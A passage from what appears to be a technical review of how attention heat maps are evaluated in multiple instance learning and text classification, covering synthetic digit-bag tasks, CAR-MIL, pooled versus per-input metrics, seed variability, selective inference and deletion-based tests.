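- **Pos-Neg.** The digits 4, 6 and 8 count as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative. A bag is class 1 if it contains more different positive digits than negative ones, and class 0 otherwise.
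- **Adjacent Pairs.** A bag is class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 3 and a 4, and class 0 otherwise.

Some labels are still conventions. In 4-Bags, class 3 requires both an 8 and a 9, but an 8 counts as support for class 3 even when the bag has no 9. No instance can represent the missing digit, as in the "both digits" task of Haab and colleagues.

The table shows the mean two-sided scores over 30 training runs of a standard attention model:

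| Explanation | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Single instances | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| xMIL-LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The "single instances" method runs the model on each image as a separate bag and uses the predicted score for the class as the explanation. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Hense and colleagues' own method, xMIL-LRP, passes the score of a class backwards through the network, layer by layer, treating the attention weights as constants. Each instance gets a positive or negative share, and in principle the shares add up to the score.

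Attention barely beats random scores on Pos-Neg, but it may still rank the relevant digits first. If attention ranks all six 8s first in a 4-Bags input with six 8s and no 9s, it gets a perfect 1 for classes 1 and 3, which the 8s support. For classes 0 and 2, which the 8s oppose, reversed attention gets only 0.12. The mean over the four classes is 0.56. This calculation leaves out any side with no instances to find, because the published scores of about 0.90 would otherwise be impossible. For a bag with six 8s and six 9s, the same calculation gives about 0.50. The observed 0.53 is therefore roughly what attention would score if it always ranked the relevant digits first. The low score shows that one ranking can't work for every class, which Hense and colleagues acknowledge as a design limitation.

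The single-instance method shows how much of the problem comes from attention weights not being specific to a class. Like attention weights, its scores are never negative, and Early and colleagues note that it cannot refute a class. But it ranks instances separately for each class. An 8 on its own gets a low score for class 0, so the 8 ranks low, as an opposing instance should. The method ignores the rest of the bag, however, so an image gets the same score in every bag. In Adjacent Pairs, where a 4 matters only if the bag also contains a 3, the method's result drops to 0.73.

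Signed scores don't guarantee a good explanation. When Hense and colleagues applied gradient times input, a simpler signed method, to a transformer, it scored 0.40, 0.44 and 0.57 on the three tasks, only slightly above random. On the same transformer, xMIL-LRP scored 0.90, 0.92 and 0.81.

For a bag with a 3 and a 4, even a correct signed map would mark both digits as supporting class 1 without showing that each counts only because the other is present. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises heat maps in general for not explaining how a model combines evidence from different regions, and proposes comparing the model's behaviour with human-readable rules.

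In one tissue slide, a model wrongly predicted that a head and neck tumour was not infected with human papillomavirus (HPV). The xMIL-LRP map showed evidence for infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found more immune cells at the border, which is a known but unreliable sign of HPV. The attention map could not separate the two regions. The single-instance scores all lay between 0.95 and 0.97, although the model's prediction for the whole slide was close to 0.

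This is an illustration rather than a test, because nobody knows the true evidence score of each patch. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the validity of such heat maps "has barely been investigated".

### CAR-MIL's second set of weights

Instead of explaining a finished model, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, train a model to produce two sets of attention weights. The *factual* weights make the prediction in the usual way. A second, *counterfactual* branch gives the same instances different weights, and the same final layer turns the new average into an alternative prediction. The training objective has three parts:

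1. The factual branch should predict the correct class.
2. Switching from the counterfactual to the factual weights should raise the score of the correct class more than that of any other class.
3. The logits of the two branches should stay close together, as measured by their average absolute difference (the L1 distance) or by a distance based on the angle between them.

The second part pushes the predictions apart while the third keeps the weights similar, so the result should be a small change in attention that weakens the correct answer. Chraki and colleagues show that, for a linear final layer and small changes measured by the L1 distance, the most efficient change concentrates on the instances that best distinguish the correct class from its competitor. The counterfactual branch shifts attention from instances that favour the correct class to those that favour the competitor.

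They tested this on 4-Bags, which they call Four Bags, and Adjacent Pairs, training each model ten times. For CAR-MIL, the factual weights stand for supporting evidence and the counterfactual branch provides the estimate of opposing evidence. For ordinary attention, reversed weights stand for opposing evidence. The paper reports the supporting side and the two-sided score, from which we can work out the approximate value of the opposing side:

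| Method | Four Bags: supporting | Four Bags: opposing | Four Bags: two-sided | Adjacent Pairs: supporting | Adjacent Pairs: opposing | Adjacent Pairs: two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.306 | 0.32 | 0.312 | 0.542 | 0.54 | 0.542 |
| Standard attention | 0.868 | 0.19 | 0.531 | 0.769 | 0.46 | 0.615 |
| Standard model, single instances | 0.879 | 0.88 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.79 | 0.785 |
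| CAR-MIL | 0.868 | 0.93 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.84 | 0.846 |

On Four Bags, CAR-MIL and standard attention are equally good at finding supporting evidence. CAR-MIL's entire gain, from 0.531 to 0.897, comes from opposing evidence, where reversed attention does worse than random scores. Reversed attention is a poor baseline because the standard model isn't trained to give opposing instances the smallest weights. Large weights would make sense for these instances, since they affect the answer. CAR-MIL has a branch for identifying opposing evidence.

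The single-instance method is a fairer comparison because it extracts class-specific scores from the same standard model. Against this method, CAR-MIL's lead on the two-sided score falls from 0.366 to 0.020 on Four Bags and from 0.231 to 0.061 on Adjacent Pairs. The single-instance method scores slightly higher than CAR-MIL on supporting evidence in Four Bags, although Chraki and colleagues write that CAR-MIL has the highest scores on both sides of the evaluation in both tasks. They did not include xMIL-LRP, which scored 0.91 on Four Bags in Hense and colleagues' experiments, using a separately trained standard attention model.

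Chraki and colleagues' own analysis also implies another baseline. With a linear final layer, each class score splits into signed contributions like the ones we calculated for the review, and computing them requires no second branch. The comparison does include a model designed to add up separate instance scores, which reached 0.768 on Four Bags and 0.676 on Adjacent Pairs, but that is a different model and classified the bags less accurately.

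A more basic problem is that neither task contains evidence against a bag's correct label. In Four Bags, a class 1 bag has 8s but no 9s, and only a 9 would oppose class 1. In class 3, both digits support the label, and class 0 has neither. In Adjacent Pairs, the digits that form a pair support class 1, and a bag without a pair has no evidence. The score therefore tests opposing evidence only for labels the bag does not have. A method can score well by recognising that an 8 counts against class 0, but the score doesn't measure whether it can find evidence against a correct label, such as "superb" in a negative review.

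For Adjacent Pairs, a simple rule would capture much of this by treating the attention weights as evidence for the predicted class and against the other one. If the standard model predicted every bag correctly, its two-sided score would rise from 0.615 to 0.769, the score of its supporting side, because both classes would then involve finding the same digits at the top of the same list. The real score would be lower because the model makes mistakes, but the rule needs no additional training.

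Pos-Neg is the task that would test the central claim. In this task, a bag with 4s, 6s and 5s belongs to class 1, although the 5s are evidence against that class. Chraki and colleagues left this task out, so it is unclear whether the counterfactual branch can find evidence against a class when the bag also contains evidence for it.

The counterfactual map may not show only evidence against a prediction, because moving attention to irrelevant instances can also weaken the prediction. In the review, shifting weight from "slow" to "plot", whose cᵢ is 0, makes "negative" less likely without involving any word that opposes it. Chraki and colleagues describe the map as showing "refuting or neutral evidence". On breast tissue slides, its correlation with the factual map was −0.67 when they trained with the L1 distance, so it was partly a reversed copy. With the angle-based distance, the correlation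 averaged 0.20 but varied widely (standard deviation 0.63).

The better evidence for CAR-MIL is its score for identifying supporting digits on Adjacent Pairs, which rose from 0.769 to 0.857, a difference of about three standard errors. That comparison does not use reversed attention. The model also classified the bags better, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.857, so the training method seems to help the model learn which digits form a pair.

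### When one side is enough

The "which" and "what" questions have the same answer if a bag is positive whenever it contains at least one positive instance. In tumour detection in lymph nodes, for example, a single patch of tumour makes the slide positive regardless of how much healthy tissue it contains, so there is no opposing evidence. Hense and colleagues accept yes-or-no instance labels as valid evidence scores in this setting.

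One-sided average precision is then sufficient and can reveal large failures. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides with outlined tumours, Chraki and colleagues report an average precision of 0.932 for standard attention and 0.948 for CAR-MIL with the L1 distance. A transformer that classified the slides almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999) reached only 0.282.

The one-sided metric also suits the modest claim that attention finds words relevant to the label, whether they support it or count against it. The value of 0.806 for the review is fair evidence for that claim, but it becomes misleading when someone presents the same map as the reasons for the prediction. This risk is greatest where inputs usually contain mixed evidence, as in film reviews or survival prediction. For example, the same slide can show a strong immune response, which suggests longer survival, and an aggressive tumour, which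 suggests shorter survival.

If only supporting words count as important, the large weight on "superb" becomes a false positive and average precision drops to 0.417, even if the model correctly used the word as a reason against its final answer. A low score can therefore mean that attention fell on irrelevant words or on opposing ones, and the evaluator has to look at the highest-ranked false positives to find out which.

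An evaluator who uses the two-sided score should report each side separately, next to the result for shuffled scores. The mean of 0.531 for standard attention on Four Bags combines a good score on one side with a below-chance score on the other, but on its own it looks like mediocre performance on both. It also helps to count how many inputs contain evidence against their own predicted label. If there are none, as in Four Bags whenever the model is right, the score cannot show whether a method finds evidence against a prediction.

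## Averaging over inputs and repeating over training runs

Most of the calculations so far have used one review and one trained model. A real evaluation covers many inputs, and training the same network twice can produce different attention weights. An evaluator has to decide how to combine the scores for each input into one number, and estimate how much that number would change with other inputs or another training run.

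### Per-input and pooled metrics

We compute a *per-input* metric within each input and average the results, but we compute a *pooled* metric once over the combined elements of all inputs. The two can differ even when the attention weights contain no errors.

For example, one input might have four elements with weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, where only the first element is important. A second input might have 20 elements, with weights of 0.12 and 0.10 on the two important ones and about 0.043 on each of the other 18.

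| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four-element input | 1 | 1 |
| 20-element input | 1 | 1 |
| Per-input mean | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled | 0.905 | 0.633 |

The pooled list has 3 important and 21 unimportant elements, which form 63 pairs. Six pairs are in the wrong order, because 0.12 and 0.10 are both smaller than the three unimportant weights of the short input. The other 57 are in the right order, a fraction of 0.905. All six errors come from comparing weights across inputs, because softmax weights shrink as inputs get longer.

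In this example, 24 of the 63 pairs compare elements from different inputs, and in a large test set almost all pairs do. If we pool 100 reviews of ten words, three of them important, there are 210,000 pairs, and only 2,100 (1%) lie within a single review. The pooled AUROC is then a very poor measure of how well attention ranks the words within a review.

Pooling can also make useless attention look good. Suppose a ten-word post has eight important words, a 100-word post has five, and attention is uniform in both. The AUROC is 0.5 within each post but 0.80 when the posts are pooled, because each word in the short post gets ten times the weight of a word in the long one, and most words in the short post are important.

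*Learning to Explain* pools the tokens of all test inputs to compute AUROC. Its HateXplain test set has 752 posts, so well under 1% of the token pairs that AUROC compares come from the same post. Someone who reads the highlights one post at a time would learn more from an AUROC computed separately for each post. Pooling could also favour methods whose scores have a similar scale in every post, which may affect the comparison between ExpNet and raw attention.

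Rescaling the weights within each input removes some of this problem. Multiplying each weight by the number of elements in its input raises the pooled AUROC in the first example to 1. *Oral cancer detection and interpretation* (2022) stretches the weights of each small bag to the range 0 to 1 before computing an AUROC over instances, which would also give 1 in that example. But stretching gives every bag an element with a score of 1, even if nothing in the bag is important.

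A pooled metric is the right choice when someone will compare elements across inputs, for example to pick the 500 most suspicious patches from all of a hospital's slides. Weights that are not comparable between slides would cause errors in that selection.

For F1, pooling means adding up the counts of correct and incorrect selections across inputs before computing the score, as *Learning to Explain* also does. Long inputs can then dominate the result. Suppose a method selects exactly the three important words in a short review. In a long review with 58 important words, it selects 58 words, 12 of them important. The F1 is 1 for the short review and 0.21 for the long one, an average of 0.60, but the pooled F1 is 0.25.

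Per-input averages have the opposite weakness, because a small input counts as much as a large one. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024), which averages AUROC and average precision over positive test inputs, includes an example with five handwritten digits, two of them important. One model gives the important digits weights of 0.290 and 0.200 and the others 0.223, 0.209 and 0.078, for an AUROC of 0.67. Swapping the weights of 0.200 and 0.209 would raise the AUROC to 0.83. The average therefore needs many such inputs.

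### Inputs with no important elements

AUROC compares important elements with unimportant ones, so it is undefined for an input if all or none of its elements are important. Suppose this is true of 40 of 100 inputs, and the other 60 have a mean AUROC of 0.80. The overall mean is 0.80 if the 40 are left out, 0.68 if each is counted as 0.5, and 0.48 if each is counted as 0.

Most evaluators leave out inputs that contain no positive instances. Keshvarikhojasteh (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification*, excludes normal tissue slides, and Haab and colleagues compute AUROC only within positive bags. This is sensible as long as the evaluator reports how many inputs remain. But the result doesn't cover heat maps of normal slides, where the weights still sum to 1 and some patch is still the darkest. For models that score each patch separately,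 comparing the largest logits of normal and tumour slides would show whether attention responds differently when there is no tumour.

*Learning to Explain* further restricts its evaluation to inputs that the classifier got right. Comparing two classifiers this way tests them on different sets of inputs. Using only the inputs that both classified correctly avoids this, but the result may not hold for harder inputs.

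### Confidence intervals

Words from the same review are not independent, so a thousand words from ten reviews provide much less evidence than a thousand words from a thousand reviews. Suppose attention selects 20 words in each of 25 reviews, and 60% of these 500 words are important. Treating the words as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of 0.56 to 0.64. But if precision varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval should be about 0.48 to 0.72.

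The bootstrap handles this if we resample whole inputs:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all elements of each one drawn.
2. Recompute the metric, per-input or pooled.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two methods, we compute the difference between them on the same draws. Inputs can come in groups. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had 547 tissue slides from only 189 patients, so they resampled patients rather than individual slides.

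*Learning to Explain* reports an F1 of 0.473 ± 0.007 for ExpNet on HateXplain, but does not say what it resampled. With 752 posts, such a narrow interval would mean that F1 typically varies by only about 0.1 between posts. That seems too little for posts with a handful of marked words, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A small number of inputs can support a clear result if the same method scores higher on all of them. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compared explanations on ten tumour slides, and the attention weights had a higher AUROC than the paper's own method, WaFR (p = 0.002). A two-sided sign test gives this p-value, 2/2¹⁰, when one method scores higher on all ten slides. With five slides, the same test could not give a p-value below 0.06, however many patches the slides contained.

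All of these intervals treat the trained model as fixed. They show how much the result might change with other inputs, but a second training run could change it much more.

### One network, 100 training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. Haab and colleagues measured how much this randomness affects attention. They used the bags of random points, handwritten digits and tumour cells described earlier, with three tasks for each kind of data. In the "one type" task, a bag is positive if it contains the only important type of instance. The other two tasks have two important types, and a bag is positive in the AND task if it contains both and in the XOR task if it contains exactly one.

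For each of the nine combinations, they tried many network configurations with different layer sizes, depths and learning rates. They kept the five with the best validation accuracy, as someone without instance labels would have to do. They then trained each of these 100 times with different random seeds, giving 4,500 models in total. They evaluated the attention weights with AUROC, which needs neither calibrated weights nor a fixed cutoff.

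They call a configuration "bad" if at least 10% of its runs have an AUROC below 0.65. The fifth column in the table is the rank correlation between a run's validation accuracy and its attention AUROC. For the last column, they took the most accurate tenth of each configuration's runs and computed the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC. The table gives the largest gap found in any configuration:

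| Data | Task | Mean AUROC | Bad configurations | Correlation with accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | One type | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Points | Both | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Points | Exactly one | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Digits | One type | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Digits | Both | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Digits | Exactly one | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
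| Cells | One type | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cells | Both | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Cells | Exactly one | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Almost half of the configurations (22 of 45) were bad, although Haab and colleagues had selected them for their accuracy. The setting with the highest mean AUROC, 0.84, also had the largest gap, 0.83. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so at least one of these accurate runs had an AUROC of 0.17 or less, far below chance. A researcher who trained the network only once could have got a nearly reversed heat map and been unable to tell from the accuracy.

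A model can be accurate with reversed attention because important instances are common in these bags. If half the instances are important and each gets only a tenth of the weight of an unimportant one, together they still get 9% of the attention. A final layer can easily distinguish that from 0%, even though the AUROC is 0. Haab and colleagues do not say whether this happened in their worst runs. They describe the typical bad model as one with almost uniform attention except on a small minority of instances, which are not necessarily important.

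Accuracy helped to identify good attention only on the random points, and only in the tasks with two important types. In two of the "one type" settings all runs reached an accuracy of 1, so Haab and colleagues could not compute the correlation between accuracy and attention quality and entered it as 0. Even where the correlation was 0.50, the most accurate runs of one configuration differed by 0.69 in attention quality. Discarding the less accurate runs is therefore not enough to avoid misleading attention.

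These results come from a favourable but unusual setting, with tiny networks (hidden layers of 2 to 64 units) and synthetic bags containing many important instances. Haab and colleagues write that other proportions gave similar results except in extreme cases, such as when one type of instance was very rare. Tissue slides are often such a case, so the failure rates in the table may not apply to them.

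### Averaging the attention of several models

Since most runs had reasonable attention, Haab and colleagues tried averaging the weights of 20 models for each bag. The averaged weights still sum to 1. They built some of these ensembles from runs of a single configuration and others from several configurations. The table shows the percentage of models or ensembles with an AUROC of 0.65 or less:

| Setting | One model | 20 models, one configuration | 20 models, several configurations |
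|---|---|---|---|
| Points, one type | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Points, both | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Points, exactly one | 42.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, both | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Other five settings | 1.3 to 11.3 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging works if the runs make different mistakes, because these partly cancel while the shared signal remains. It can help even when most single models rank poorly, as they did on the points in the "both" task, where the mean AUROC was only 0.59.

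Ensembling fails when runs of a configuration make the same mistake. In the "one type" task on the points, ensembles of runs from a single configuration were bad as often as single models. The 5.3% failure rate is an average over five configurations, and Haab and colleagues note that such averages hide configurations where ensembling fails badly. If all the failures came from one configuration, more than a quarter of its ensembles were bad. Mixing configurations removed the problem in this task but did not help with the digits in the "both" task.

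An average also gives more influence to models with sharper attention. Suppose two models give four elements the weights 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and a third gives them 0.02, 0.94, 0.02 and 0.02. Only the first element is important. The averages are 0.27 for the first element and 0.45 for the second, so averaging ranks the wrong element first, although two of the three models ranked the right one first. Averaging the ranks would put the first element on top. Haab and colleagues suspect that disagreement between models explains the remaining failures and suggest majority voting, but they did not test it.

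Whether an ensemble is useful depends on what the heat map is for. A biologist can use the averaged weights to learn which cells distinguish dangerous tumours, because the question is about the tumours. But the averaged map can't explain why a hospital's model flagged a patient, because it may differ completely from that model's own attention. Training several models is still worthwhile for the hospital, because strong disagreement between their maps shows, without any labels, that any one map is a poor guide to the disease.

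### Results on tissue slides

Later studies of real tissue slides used far fewer training runs. Keshvarikhojasteh trained several kinds of model with five seeds each and compared their patch scores with outlines of tumours. The slides came from CAMELYON16 and from CATCH, a set of skin tumours of dogs. "Average of patch predictions" is a model without attention that classifies every patch and averages the results:

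| Dataset | Model | AUROC for slides | AUPRC for patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Attention | 0.847 | 0.585 ± 0.010 |
| CAMELYON16 | Max pooling | 0.798 | 0.225 ± 0.010 |
| CAMELYON16 | Average of patch predictions | 0.581 | 0.784 ± 0.078 |
| CATCH | Attention | 0.987 | 0.910 ± 0.007 |
| CATCH | Max pooling | 0.998 | 0.654 ± 0.004 |
| CATCH | Average of patch predictions | 0.983 | 0.853 ± 0.004 |

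On CATCH, the best classifier was the worst at locating tumour, and on CAMELYON16 the worst classifier was the best at it. This supports the finding that classification accuracy is a poor guide to heat map quality, though the results compare different types of model, not runs of the same one. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature. Its map shows which patches supplied those values, so most patches probably have tied scores.

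The standard deviations for attention are small, which seems to contradict Haab and colleagues. They may be small because these models use fixed image features from a pretrained network, which leaves less to vary between runs. But five runs can easily include no failures even if some runs do occasionally fail. If 10% of runs were bad, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no bad runs in five, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

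In experiments by Chraki and colleagues, CAR-MIL scored higher than standard attention at finding supporting digits on Adjacent Pairs (0.857 against 0.769, averaged over ten runs). The standard deviation between runs was about 0.06 for each model. If the results are roughly normally distributed, comparing a single run of each would therefore favor the model with the lower average about one time in six. The standard deviation indicates how much a user's own model may differ from the average. The uncertainty in the average itself is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 0.02 here.

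A claim about a training method has to account for variation across both inputs and training runs. Suppose the standard error from the choice of inputs is 0.02 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.06. With one run, the combined standard error is 0.063, and even an unlimited test set would only lower it to 0.060. Averaging over ten runs lowers it to 0.028. A claim about one trained model only has to account for the uncertainty from the inputs.

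Averages over a whole test set can be stable even when single heat maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that importance maps from other methods also vary with the seed, but found that its own correlations, which summarise many maps, changed little. Stable averages therefore do not guarantee that one patient's map would stay similar after retraining.

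Averages can also hide what a typical user would see. Hernandez and colleagues trained attention models to distinguish seven types of breast tissue, using features from four large pretrained networks. Within each slide, the AUROC of attention for the lesion that determined the label averaged 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the network. It was as high on misclassified slides as on correctly classified ones. Yet in 60% to 73% of the slides with atypical lesions, none of the 16 patches with the most attention lay inside the lesion.

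The lesions covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, so 16 random patches would miss a lesion of that size about 97% of the time. Attention did much better than chance but still failed on most slides. Some of the apparent misses may have been correct, because the pathologists' outlines did not cover every lesion. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that attention maps are not evidence of a correct diagnosis. For someone who looks only at the darkest patches, the share of slides where those patches contain any lesion is more informative than the mean AUROC.

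### Testing the selected regions

A pathologist cannot use metrics averaged over inputs to judge whether one dark patch on one slide means anything. An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this, because the patch was already selected, using attention, for looking unusual. If we pick the most unusual of 20 normal patches and test it at the 5% level as if we had chosen it in advance, we get a false positive 64% of the time.

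*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) proposed a test for the attention maps of image transformers. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed one for tissue slides. It asks whether a high-attention patch differs from similar normal tissue:

1. Fix a cutoff for the attention logits in advance. On CAMELYON16, they used separate normal slides and set it so that 5% of normal patches would pass.
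2. For each patch that passes, find the three most similar patches in a reference set of 1,009 normal ones, and take the most central of the three for comparison.
3. Measure the distance between the features of the two patches.
4. Compute how likely such a large distance would be if the patches differed only by random noise, counting only outcomes in which the procedure would still select the tested patch and the same comparison patch.

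The restriction in the last step, known as selective inference, corrects for both choices. Selecting by attention biases the distance upward, and comparing a patch with its closest match biases it downward. In simulations with a very strict attention cutoff, an ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the new test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested 30 normal slides and 9 slides with large tumours from one hospital. Of the 297 patches that passed the cutoff on the normal slides, 3.7% differed significantly from normal tissue, compared with 57.0% of the 1,962 that passed on the tumour slides. With a much cruder correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible selections, 11.7% of the patches on the tumour slides were significant and none on the normal slides were.

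Because the cutoff applies to logits rather than softmax weights, a normal slide can have very few high-attention patches. The average was about 10 per normal slide and 218 per tumour slide. The method is therefore informative for normal slides, where AUROC is undefined.

A significant patch is not necessarily tumour, since an ink mark would also differ from normal tissue, and a patch may be abnormal even if the test finds no significant difference. The calculation assumes random noise of the same size in every feature, which is a strong simplification for tissue images. The 57.0% comes from only nine slides, so it could be quite different on nine others.

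The test also treats the trained network as fixed. If the network were trained with another seed, different patches could be just as significant. Even if a patch passes the test with every seed, this shows only that the patch looks unusual, and the model might make the same prediction without it.

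## Testing the scores against the model's own behaviour

We can test whether a model needs a word or an image patch by removing it and running the model again. Label-based metrics such as AUROC, F1 and attention mass instead compare the attention weights with labels that do not depend on the model, so they would give the same result even if the final layer ignored every heavily weighted word.

### Deletion and insertion curves

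A *deletion curve* plots the model's confidence in its original prediction as we remove elements one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If the scores identify what the model relies on, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For an *insertion curve*, we start from an empty input and add the elements back in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose again that the model labels the example review "negative", with the same contributions as before: 0.20 from "slow", 0.14 from "thin" and −0.15 from "superb", for a total of 0.19. To get a confidence, we multiply the total by 10 and apply a sigmoid, which gives 0.87. As before, deleting a word only redistributes its weight among the others. The table compares two orders of deletion:

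| Words deleted | By attention weight | Confidence | By contribution to "negative" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.87 | | 0.87 |
| 1 | superb | 0.99 | slow | 0.47 |
| 2 | acting | 1.00 | thin | 0.12 |
| 3 | thin | 1.00 | acting | 0.06 |
| 4 | slow | 0.50 | plot | 0.04 |

If we connect the points with straight lines and divide the area under them by the four deletions, we get 0.92 for attention and 0.28 for the contributions. Deleting "superb" makes the model more confident, because the word was evidence against the label. Deleting one word at random would leave an average confidence of 0.83, so attention starts out worse than chance on this test, although its AUROC against the annotator's highlights is 0.905.

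Many papers call the area under such a curve "AUC", which is easy to confuse with AUROC. Unlike AUROC, the area under a confidence curve has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how confident the model is and how easily that confidence drops. An area of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing the area that a random order gives for the same model and inputs.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

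For a set of selected words, DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark uses two related measures. Let p be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for the whole input:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(selected words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the model misses the selected words when they are gone. Low sufficiency is good, because it means they are enough to keep the prediction. For the review:

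| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb, acting (largest weights) | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| slow, thin (largest contributions) | 0.75 | −0.13 |
| superb, thin, slow (annotator) | 0.37 | −0.10 |

The two measures can disagree when an input is redundant. In the earlier bag with 125 instances of the digit 3, a single 3 may be sufficient for the prediction and still have a comprehensiveness close to zero.

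### Weak correlations and alternative weights

Researchers began testing attention in this way on a large scale in 2019. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

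For the first test, they compared attention with gradients and with the change in output after leaving out one word. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table shows mean values, with a range where the two classes differ:

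| Dataset | Recurrent network: gradients | Recurrent network: leaving out a word | Averaging model: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| bAbI (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

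The averaging model processes each word separately before averaging, so each attention weight applies to a single word. Its attention weights correlate highly with gradients partly because Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when computing gradients, which makes each word's gradient its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word. In the recurrent network, a word can also affect the output through the vectors at other positions, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the low correlations.

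"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shuffled the attention weights of each input 100 times without changing anything else. In many cases the output barely changed, even when the original attention had concentrated on a few words. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For many inputs, the search found almost completely different weights.

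This is often possible because the new weights only have to match one number. The example review has ten weights to adjust, and putting 0.81 on "plot", 0.19 on "thin" and zero on the other eight words gives exactly the original score of 0.19 for "negative".

The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicated the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the attention component may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations.

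### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a more modest standard. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. They zeroed some of the weights, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. Without rescaling, the summary vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

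The models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and where it did not, the two weights tended to be similar. But in the large majority of cases, erasing the largest weight didn't change the decision. This is more surprising than it would be for models that average over single words, because many of these models averaged over ten or fewer sentences.

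They then erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in each of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In some models, the decision didn't change until most of the weights had been erased.

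The gradient order uses the predicted class, which gives it an advantage over attention. In the review, it would put "slow" and "thin" first, and deleting "slow" alone flips the decision. Attention would start with "superb", and deleting that word only strengthens the decision. This advantage can't explain the whole difference, because the gradient order also had it in models without an encoder, where attention did about as well or better. The encoder's mixing of information across words is therefore probably part of the problem, as Jain and Wallace suspected. Models whose encoder used only neighbouring words also changed their decisions after fewer erasures than recurrent models did.

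### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, with no attention component that could produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which leaves a lot of freedom to choose weights that match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

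They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. With all weights fixed to be equal, the F1 for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and for the newsgroup posts from 0.942 to 0.934. We learn little from shuffling the weights of such a model, since it performs almost as well with equal weights. They dropped both datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied little on SST. On hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable. Haab and colleagues later found much larger differences between runs on synthetic bags.

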